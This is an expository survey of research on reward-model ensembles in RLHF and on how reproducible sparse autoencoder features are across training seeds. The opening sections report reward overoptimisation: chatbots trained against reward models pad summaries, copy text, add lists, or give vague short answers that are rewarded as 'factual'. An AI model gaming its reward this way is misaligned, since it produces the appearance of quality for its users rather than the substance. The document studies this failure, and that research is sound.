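Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific behaviors that reinforcement learning had exaggerated. With the ensemble as the reward, summaries on TL;DR roughly doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the original posts. On XSum/NLI, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A short, vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against each of the five members separately had the same effect, so averaging them could not prevent it.

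List formatting was a slightly different case because the five reward models did not all behave alike. About 8% of the replies in the human comparisons contained a list, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, the share of replies with a list rose to roughly 50% for three of the five reward models, and also for the ensemble, which averaged all five.

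The reward models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake about length. Suppose that people slightly prefer longer summaries within the range they have seen, and that each of five reward models learns to add $wz$ points to a summary's score, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average. The weight $w$ differs slightly between models, with values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The bonuses then run from 0.8 to 1.2 for a summary with $z = 1$, and from 8 to 12 for an absurdly long one with $z = 10$. The models disagree more about the long summary in absolute terms, but they all score it far higher. Taking the lowest score doesn't help, because the lowest bonus also rises from 0.8 to 8. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average doesn't help either, because the resulting bonus is $(\bar{w} - s)z$, where $\bar{w}$ and $s$ are the average and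 standard deviation of the weights, and this still increases with length as long as $\bar{w}$ is larger than $s$.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot's answers far from that data. Agreement between the reward models there is weak evidence that their scores are right, because the models share an architecture, an objective and a set of human comparisons, and any of these can lead them to extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

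### More and less optimistic results

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion shortly before, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five smaller reward models on those labels. All five started from the same pretrained network, which made them what Eisenstein and colleagues call a fine-tuning ensemble. The seed changed only the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

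Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In one experiment they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Selecting by the average eventually led to worse answers, but selecting by the other two, more cautious rules did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than those of single models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably reduced performance.

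The difference in labels probably explains part of the contrast. Random flips add errors but do not consistently favour long answers or lists, whereas people's choices might. The gold model also defines success in these experiments, so if it overrated lists, a chatbot that learned to write more of them would count as improved. The choice of rule may matter too. In the length example, a variance penalty grows with $z^2$, so it must eventually outweigh the bonus. But with a multiplier of 0.5, which Coste and colleagues preferred for best-of-$n$ selection, the combined score would keep rising until a summary was 50 standard deviations longer than average.

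The earlier *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, used ensembles to choose which comparisons were most worth labelling. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the results were negative, and Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model had made the ensemble members too similar. The experiments with T5 support part of this explanation, since reward models from one pretraining run do share more of their errors. But Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared a pretrained model and still helped, so sharing one does not by itself make an ensemble useless.

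### Ten scoring layers on one network

Two later papers by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), report large disagreements among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. Both papers appear to describe the same ten models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

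The ten models are also not fully independent, because they differ only in their final scoring layer. The researchers trained one full reward model, based on Google's Gemma-2B-it, froze everything except its scoring layer, and attached nine more. They then trained all ten layers for half a pass through about 50,000 comparisons. Each layer is a linear function of the same 2,048 internal numbers, much like a linear probe, so the experiment is closer to measuring one network ten times than to training ten networks.

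In their 2024 paper, Banerjee and colleagues separated constant offsets from differences that could affect a ranking. For each prompt in a public benchmark, they calculated two variances across the ten models: that of the preferred answer's score, and that of its lead over the rejected answer. A constant offset changes the score but cancels out of the lead. On reasoning questions, the score variance averaged 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 20, while the lead variance averaged 0.09. On chat questions, the averages were 4.22 and 2.37.

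If the scores of the two answers varied independently and by the same amount, the variance of the lead would be twice that of a single score, or 9.42 for reasoning and 8.44 for chat. The observed variances are 1% and 28% of these values. Nearly all the apparent disagreement on reasoning questions is therefore a shift that both answers share, which doesn't affect which answer a single model ranks higher. On chat questions, the shared shift leaves a substantial part of the disagreement unexplained.

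These numbers show that the models differ by more than constant offsets, as Banerjee and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper. They also describe the remaining variance as disagreement about preferences, which the variance alone cannot establish. One model might put the preferred answer ahead by one point and another by four, and both would still choose it. Because the new layers were trained so briefly, some of the spread may also be left over from their random starting weights.

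This kind of disagreement can still be useful. In another experiment in the 2024 paper, Banerjee and colleagues trained twenty scoring layers on a different network, this time without freezing it. They used one layer's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning and the spread among the other nineteen to estimate how uncertain each reward was. With the loosest limit on how much training could change a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, ordinary training left it no better than at the start in 64% of cases. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty reduced this only to 62%, while centring the rewards and dividing each by its variance reduced it to 5%. The judge was a reward model from AlpacaFarm, which also supplied the human comparisons, so it may have missed errors it shared with the scoring layers.

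### What reward models inherit from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favored variations of "Freedom".

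To test this more broadly, Christian and colleagues used a psychologists' list of words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and relationships ("friends", "love"). Among the ten highest-scoring answers of the Gemma-based models, an average of five concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 for relationships and 2.33 for achievement. The original Llama and Gemma models, before reward-model training, showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

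Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. However, reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, but their training included a term designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, and this term may have preserved the model's biases too.

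Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, architecture and developer, so these gaps do not measure the effect of a pretraining seed, but they suggest how the seed could matter in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Where the human comparisons provide little information about an answer, its score depends more on what the network learned before training on them. The gaps narrow with more data, as one would expect from underdetermination. But people disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, and on such questions more comparisons need not favour a single answer.

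## How many sparse autoencoder features return under a new seed

Researchers who name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need to know how many of those features would return if they trained the SAE again on the same fixed network with a new seed. They can't average two lists of named features the way a developer can average the scores that five reward models give to an answer.

### How training makes the features sparse

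An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into one raw number per feature. A ReLU SAE sets the negative numbers to zero and keeps the rest. Its sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty), which pushes features that contribute little down to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the penalty's side effects. An SAE could lower the penalty without switching any feature off by halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every dictionary entry. Training usually prevents this by fixing the length of each entry at 1. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are clearly present.

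A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest raw numbers and sets all others to zero. If the raw numbers are 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9, a ReLU SAE keeps the three positive ones, while a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ keeps only 3.0 and 0.9. The developer sets the number of active features directly by choosing $k$, so the training loss needs no L1 penalty and can measure mainly how well the SAE rebuilds the activation.

### Matching two dictionaries

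Researchers usually measure how alike two features are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Many studies count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold on SAEs for the smaller Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no pair reached 0.7. Without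 the rotation, matched features also tended to fire on the same pieces of text, with a median correlation of 0.90.

There are two common ways to choose the pairs. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature already has the same one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that two SAEs have three features each, with these similarities:

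| First SAE | Percentage signs (second SAE) | Frequency adverbs (second SAE) | Punctuation (second SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage signs | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Frequency adverbs | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Legal citations | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs the legal-citation feature with the percentage-sign feature, at a similarity of 0.50. The Hungarian algorithm pairs it with the punctuation feature instead, at 0.45, because the percentage-sign feature is already paired with a much more similar feature. Neither pair reaches the 0.7 threshold, so a third of the features in the first dictionary have no match. Yet the average similarity of the Hungarian pairs is (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.45)/3 = 0.80.

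Song and colleagues use this kind of average, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with $d$ features each, $a_i$ in one and $a'_j$ in the other, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value means that two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

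### Features that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule and found that 42% of features were shared. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by dictionary direction and once by encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same share. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, the share was 30%.

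Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no close match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each other run, independently of the rest, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So features must differ widely in how likely they are to return. The number of features found in only one run was still falling slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

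Many unmatched features are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation distinguished 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.10. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and features that more runs share get better explanations on average.

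### Size, sparsity and training length

A smaller share of features returns in larger dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages) from Google's gemini-embedding-2. They matched dictionary directions one to one across two seeds, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Features in the SAE | Active features ($k$) | Matched | Unmatched | Share matched |
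|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 42 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 532 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 14,912 | 54.5% |

The share fell, but the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. The large dictionary is therefore still the better choice for a researcher who wants as many reproducible features as possible, provided they train it at least twice to identify them. Part of the last drop in the share may be due to $k$, which doubled between the second and third rows.

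Paulo and Belrose had also found that raising $k$ reduces the overlap. Lim and colleagues measured this with three seeds on Pythia 70M, using dictionaries of 8,192 features, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64.2% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features rarely fired at $k = 256$. Only 21.4% fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. An SAE with $k = 256$ is hardly sparse on this model, because it uses 256 active features to represent each 512-dimensional activation vector.

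These comparisons use the trained weights directly, so a larger test set could not remove the disagreement, but longer training reduces it. Lim and colleagues looked at regularly firing features that had a match in both other runs or in neither. The share with matches in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. So some of the disagreement between briefly trained SAEs comes from unfinished training.

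### A share of 42% and a score of 0.80

Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE as just a useful way of dividing up the space of activations. Song and colleagues consider this too pessimistic and argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely report it alongside reconstruction error. If the same features return under a new seed, researchers can reuse their explanations after retraining instead of naming thousands of features again. People who edit a feature to steer a model or remove knowledge from it already assume that the feature is stable.

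Some of Song and colleagues' evidence comes from artificial data with known features. They generated 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space and built each data point from three of them. TopK SAEs with the right size and sparsity recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The TopK result agrees with a theorem that such data have only one sparse dictionary under certain conditions.

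Agreement between runs fell when the number of features in the SAE didn't match the number of true features. With 80 true features and 160 in the SAE, the learned features matched the true ones well (0.95) but matched those of other runs less well (0.77), because several learned features could fit the same true one. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the features are wrong. With 800 true features and only 80 in the SAE, the match to the true features was 0.75 and the match between runs was 0.60. Song and colleagues think SAEs for language models are in this second situation, since a language model probably represents far more concepts than an SAE has features.

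Their main result on a real network is a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. Matched features with more similar directions also had more similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the explanations of the two features in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12.

An average of 0.80 is consistent with a share of 42%. If a third of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues report that 2,743 of their 16,383 pairs (17%) had a similarity below 0.58, so at most 83% can have passed the 0.7 threshold. With that many low scores, at least about 48% must have passed it for the average to reach 0.80. Their runs probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's, although Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder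 weights to match.

| Study | SAE trained on | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, output of one feedforward block | 32,768 | Same partner by dictionary and encoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average dictionary similarity | 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | One-to-one dictionary match of at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
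| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Dictionary match of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64.2% |

Besides using different measures, the two studies of Pythia 160M trained their SAEs differently. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half as large, which favours agreement. They trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network adds to, instead of the output of one block. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is a score achieved through careful tuning rather than a typical one. Paulo and Belrose, however, trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues, which should have increased their overlap.

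Both sides can be right, because a dictionary can be fairly consistent and still leave out many interpretable features. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds, as Song and colleagues wanted, while describing the features as one valid approximate decomposition, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's view.

### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

Studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent across seeds. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. This fits an earlier finding by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds, as measured by nearest-neighbour matching. Gerasimov and colleagues later found almost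 no unstable features in ReLU SAEs. But Song and colleagues report higher scores for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M.

Rare features probably explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many features that hardly ever fired, and these matched poorly and pulled down the average. If a fifth of a dictionary is nearly unused and matches at 0.15, the PW-MCC is only 0.83 even if every other feature matches perfectly. The unused share was larger in one of Braun and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, where only about 26,000 of 46,080 features were still in use after training. A researcher could therefore rank ReLU above TopK when ignoring unused features and below it when counting them.

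The two studies also used different settings, and neither establishes that ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable in general. Song and colleagues tuned each type for its own best consistency, so the two types may not have been equally sparse. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them at similar sparsity, but their ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately. An SAE that captures less may be easier to reproduce because it leaves out details that would differ between runs.

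The training objective can matter more than the choice between ReLU and TopK for whether features return. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's final output instead of the activations at one layer. These learned quite different features from different seeds. When they also required the SAEs to preserve the activations of later layers, the features became similar across seeds again. Apparently, many dictionaries can produce the same output, but few of them also preserve the later activations.

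### Features that change with dictionary size

Even if every feature returned under a new seed, the features might not be basic units of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. Changing the seed tests only uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by changing the size of the dictionary.

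Completeness was tested by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the added feature duplicated it. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, and the first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

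Larger dictionaries also combine simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature and describe a blue square with just one. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser. Two large SAEs with different seeds could therefore both learn "blue square" and match perfectly, even though it is not a basic unit.

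Leask and colleagues found such combinations in practice by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that larger SAEs recover more of a fixed set of basic features, starting with the most common. In their SAE with 4,096 features, 72.6% had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. With a different seed for the smaller SAE, the figure was 72.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features always change with SAE size, but more than a quarter of the features did not persist. The result also comes from SAEs trained on text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on activations inside a language model.

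### Agreement that comes from shared starting weights

Matching features are evidence of a common structure only if the SAEs could have learned different ones. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, all started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. Another group had matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose think this agreement probably depends on the shared seed. If feature 312 starts in the same direction in two SAEs and training moves it only a little, the two versions will match whether or not the layers have anything in common.

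A shared data order could have a similar but milder effect. Like Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues gave all their runs the same data in the same order, and they warn that this probably makes features easier to match.

A later study found very high agreement for a similar reason. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, trained SAEs on PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images and contains a version of Gemma 2. They retrained the SAEs for eight layers with a new seed and data order. The two versions of a feature had an average similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5% of features had their best match at the same position in the other dictionary.

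The positions of the matched features reveal the cause, because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. If two SAEs with 16,384 features start from independent random weights, only about one feature should have its best match at the same position in the other SAE, even if both learn exactly the same features. Batra and colleagues had started each SAE from the trained Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer, so runs with different seeds began with the same features in the same order. This time the runs shared a trained dictionary, not just random initial weights, and further training changed it little. Compared with the original dictionaries across all 26 layers, 96.4% of features kept their direction and none moved to another position.

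Batra and colleagues chose this method to see how training on images changes each existing feature. The retraining shows that their results do not depend much on the seed of the last stage, but not that SAEs trained from scratch would find the same features. They also trained some SAEs from random weights on another image model, and these had little similarity to the original dictionary. But that comparison also matched features position by position, so it would have missed identical features in a different order. A proper test would start two SAEs from separate random weights and let each feature match any position in the other dictionary.

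## Why some sparse autoencoder features do not return

Paulo and Belrose had only nine SAEs, so they could estimate only roughly how often any single feature returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

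### Features that almost always or almost never return

The reappearance rate of a feature is the share of other runs that contain a close match to it. For a feature with direction $e_i$ in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $e_j^{(k)}$ is feature $j$ in the $k$-th of the other 95 SAEs. The term in the sum is 1 if the best match reaches a similarity of 0.7, and 0 otherwise. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95%, which means a match in 91 or more of the other runs. They called it unstable if its rate was at most 5%, or four runs. By these definitions, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

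Features returned, on average, in about 75% of runs. If every feature had that chance of returning, nearly all would return in 58 to 84 of the 95 runs, so the features differ widely in reproducibility, as they did in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the exact shares depend on the cut-offs, but the main pattern held when they varied them.

Unfinished training explains only a small part of the instability. As training length increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Training ten times as long as in the main experiment removed only about a fifth of the unstable features.

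The type of SAE made a bigger difference. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. One JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE with 80 active features both reproduced 90.2% of the variance in the activations. However, only 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's. The unstable share also varied with the network and layer, from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2, and it reached 47% for one large dictionary on Pythia 160M. So the 10% in the main experiment depends on the type of SAE, the network and the layer.

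### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Song and colleagues had found a similar link between frequency and consistency on Pythia 160M. Their rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to the matching features in another run, while the most frequent ones averaged 0.96.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. A language model wrote explanations of the features in one of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs. One unstable feature responded to "wr" at the start of words, while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among explanations that passed a basic accuracy check, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. After seeing 100 labelled examples,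 GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone whether a feature was stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features of each kind to zero. They measured how much worse the SAE then reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed four for every stable one. Four average unstable features fire on 0.72% of tokens in total, more than one average stable feature does. Removing stable features still worsened both measures far more.

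### Different directions in the same subspace

A feature can fail to return even when every run represents the same information. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane and points in every direction within it equally often. One SAE has three features in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another has its three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

Both SAEs can rebuild every point in the plane exactly, with at most two active features. For a point at 30 degrees and distance 1 from the origin, the first SAE uses its 0-degree feature at a strength of 1.15 and its 120-degree feature at 0.58. The second uses its 60-degree feature at 1.15 and its 300-degree feature at 0.58. Reconstruction error, the number of active features and their total strength are all the same, so the training objective does not favor either SAE. But each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of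 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features.

More data of the same kind would not settle which three directions to use, so the individual features are underdetermined. The two SAEs are equivalent for someone who needs only the plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of something similar in GPT-2, though in many more dimensions. They measured the effective rank of each group of features, roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions spread. In sets of equal size, the unstable features spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, and the stable ones over about 620. The directions that best summarised the unstable features of one run also approximated those of other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run did almost as well on another.

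Any two 450-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space must overlap to some extent. On average, a random direction in that space would have 450/768 = 59% of its squared length inside any fixed subspace of that size. The evidence for a shared subspace is therefore how little accuracy is lost in going from one run to another, rather than the overlap itself.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly under every seed, but the features they learned for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. The subspace these features spanned was still more similar across runs than expected by chance.

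The plane alone does not explain a return rate as low as 25%. At a threshold of 0.7, a direction matches everything within about 46 degrees on either side, so four evenly spaced features could match any direction in the plane. If each SAE had spread 20 features evenly around the plane, all of them would have returned. Many of the learned features must have bunched together or picked up components from outside the plane. Ambiguity can lower the return rate more in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7.

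The artificial data contained enough information to locate the 20 features more accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues took the data points where exactly one unstable feature was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that feature's contribution. They then sorted the results into 20 clusters, whose centres were much closer to the true features than the learned directions were. However, this required knowing that there were 20 features. Putting the improved directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction, which suggests that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does little to favour these directions.

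### When only one sparse dictionary fits

Song and colleagues base their case for consistent SAEs on a theorem from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011). It concerns data of the form $x = Af$, where the columns of $A$ are the features and $f$ is a code, a list of feature strengths with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition if two different codes of this kind never produce the same data point:

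$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'.$$

Equivalently, no feature in any set of $2k$ is a weighted sum of the others. For a dictionary with $d$ features, the theorem guarantees that there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If $A$ satisfies the spark condition, then any other dictionary of $d$ features that exactly reproduces the $n$ data points, using at most $k$ features for each, must be the same as $A$ except for the order and scale of its features.

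Three features in one plane violate the spark condition whenever $k$ is at least 2. Take features of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The first and third add up to the second:

$$(1,\,0) + (-0.5,\,0.87) = (0.5,\,0.87).$$

The codes (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) therefore produce the same data point, and no one can tell from that point alone which code is right. The same problem arises for any three features in a plane, because at least one is always a weighted sum of the other two.

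Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes dictionaries towards the spark condition. They prove that a dictionary satisfies this condition if the encoder can recover every code with at most $k$ active features from the data point the code produces. No encoder can do this for the three features above, because different codes can produce the same data point and an encoder returns only one code for each data point.

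Song and colleagues' experiment had 16 known features, three active at a time, which gives $\binom{16}{3} = 560$ combinations of active features. The theorem's formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ data points, but they used only 50,000. The larger number is for a single set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the condition, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, later reduced that requirement to 17,936. For one given dictionary, Hillar and Sommer also prove that four random codes for each combination, or 2,240 data points, are enough with probability one. A random set of 50,000 includes about 89 for each combination.

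Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the spark condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their example, five features are at right angles to one another and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. This violates the condition for two active features, because the sixth minus the first equals the third plus the fifth. But if the features form a ring and only neighbours are ever active together, the third and fifth never occur as a pair, and enough data determine the dictionary uniquely. Whether a language model's features can be recovered may thus depend on which of them occur together as well as on their directions.

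The theorem supports few conclusions about the SAEs on GPT-2. It applies to dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly, but the SAEs in the main experiment left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the result to noisy data, but only if the errors are small enough. Neither result guarantees that training will find the unique dictionary when there is one.

### Good explanations from random networks

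Paulo and Belrose found that many features without a match in another run were still easy to explain. This is weak evidence that the network learned them, because SAEs also find easily explained features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and used the explanations to predict where the features would fire.

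Explanations of SAE features often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially for larger networks. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words. When Heap and colleagues replaced each input token's representation with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

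The features themselves did differ. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that SAEs learn something of interest from trained networks, and claim only that a high average explanation score does not show this.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed and most features became unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds. Many of the explanations still scored well, so comparing seeds revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the explanation scores did not show. Lim and colleagues also found a low stable share on the trained Pythia 70M when the SAE was hardly sparse, so a low share alone does not mean that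 a network is untrained.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

The plane in the earlier example had no preferred directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect differences between seeds because many concepts vary continuously instead of lying along a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for days of the week form a ring, while those for colours form a curved surface. Gradually moving an activation from the typical Wednesday position to the typical Thursday position changed the model's predictions smoothly, so these shapes affect what the model does.

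An SAE can represent such a ring in two main ways. A small group of features can span the space containing it, with all of them active for every day and only their strengths changing. Alternatively, each feature can cover one stretch of the ring, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell between the two, with many partly redundant features for each concept. Many choices of such features are equally good, so one run might learn a feature for Monday and Tuesday, and the next a feature for Tuesday and Wednesday.

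This explanation is plausible, but it only partly fits the GPT-2 results, where the unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, not to days or colours. The shapes are also open to interpretation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circle can also arise when a network compresses several correlated one-dimensional features into one layer. Gerasimov and colleagues show with artificial data that ambiguity within a shared subspace can make features unstable, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real language model.

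### Building a dictionary from several runs

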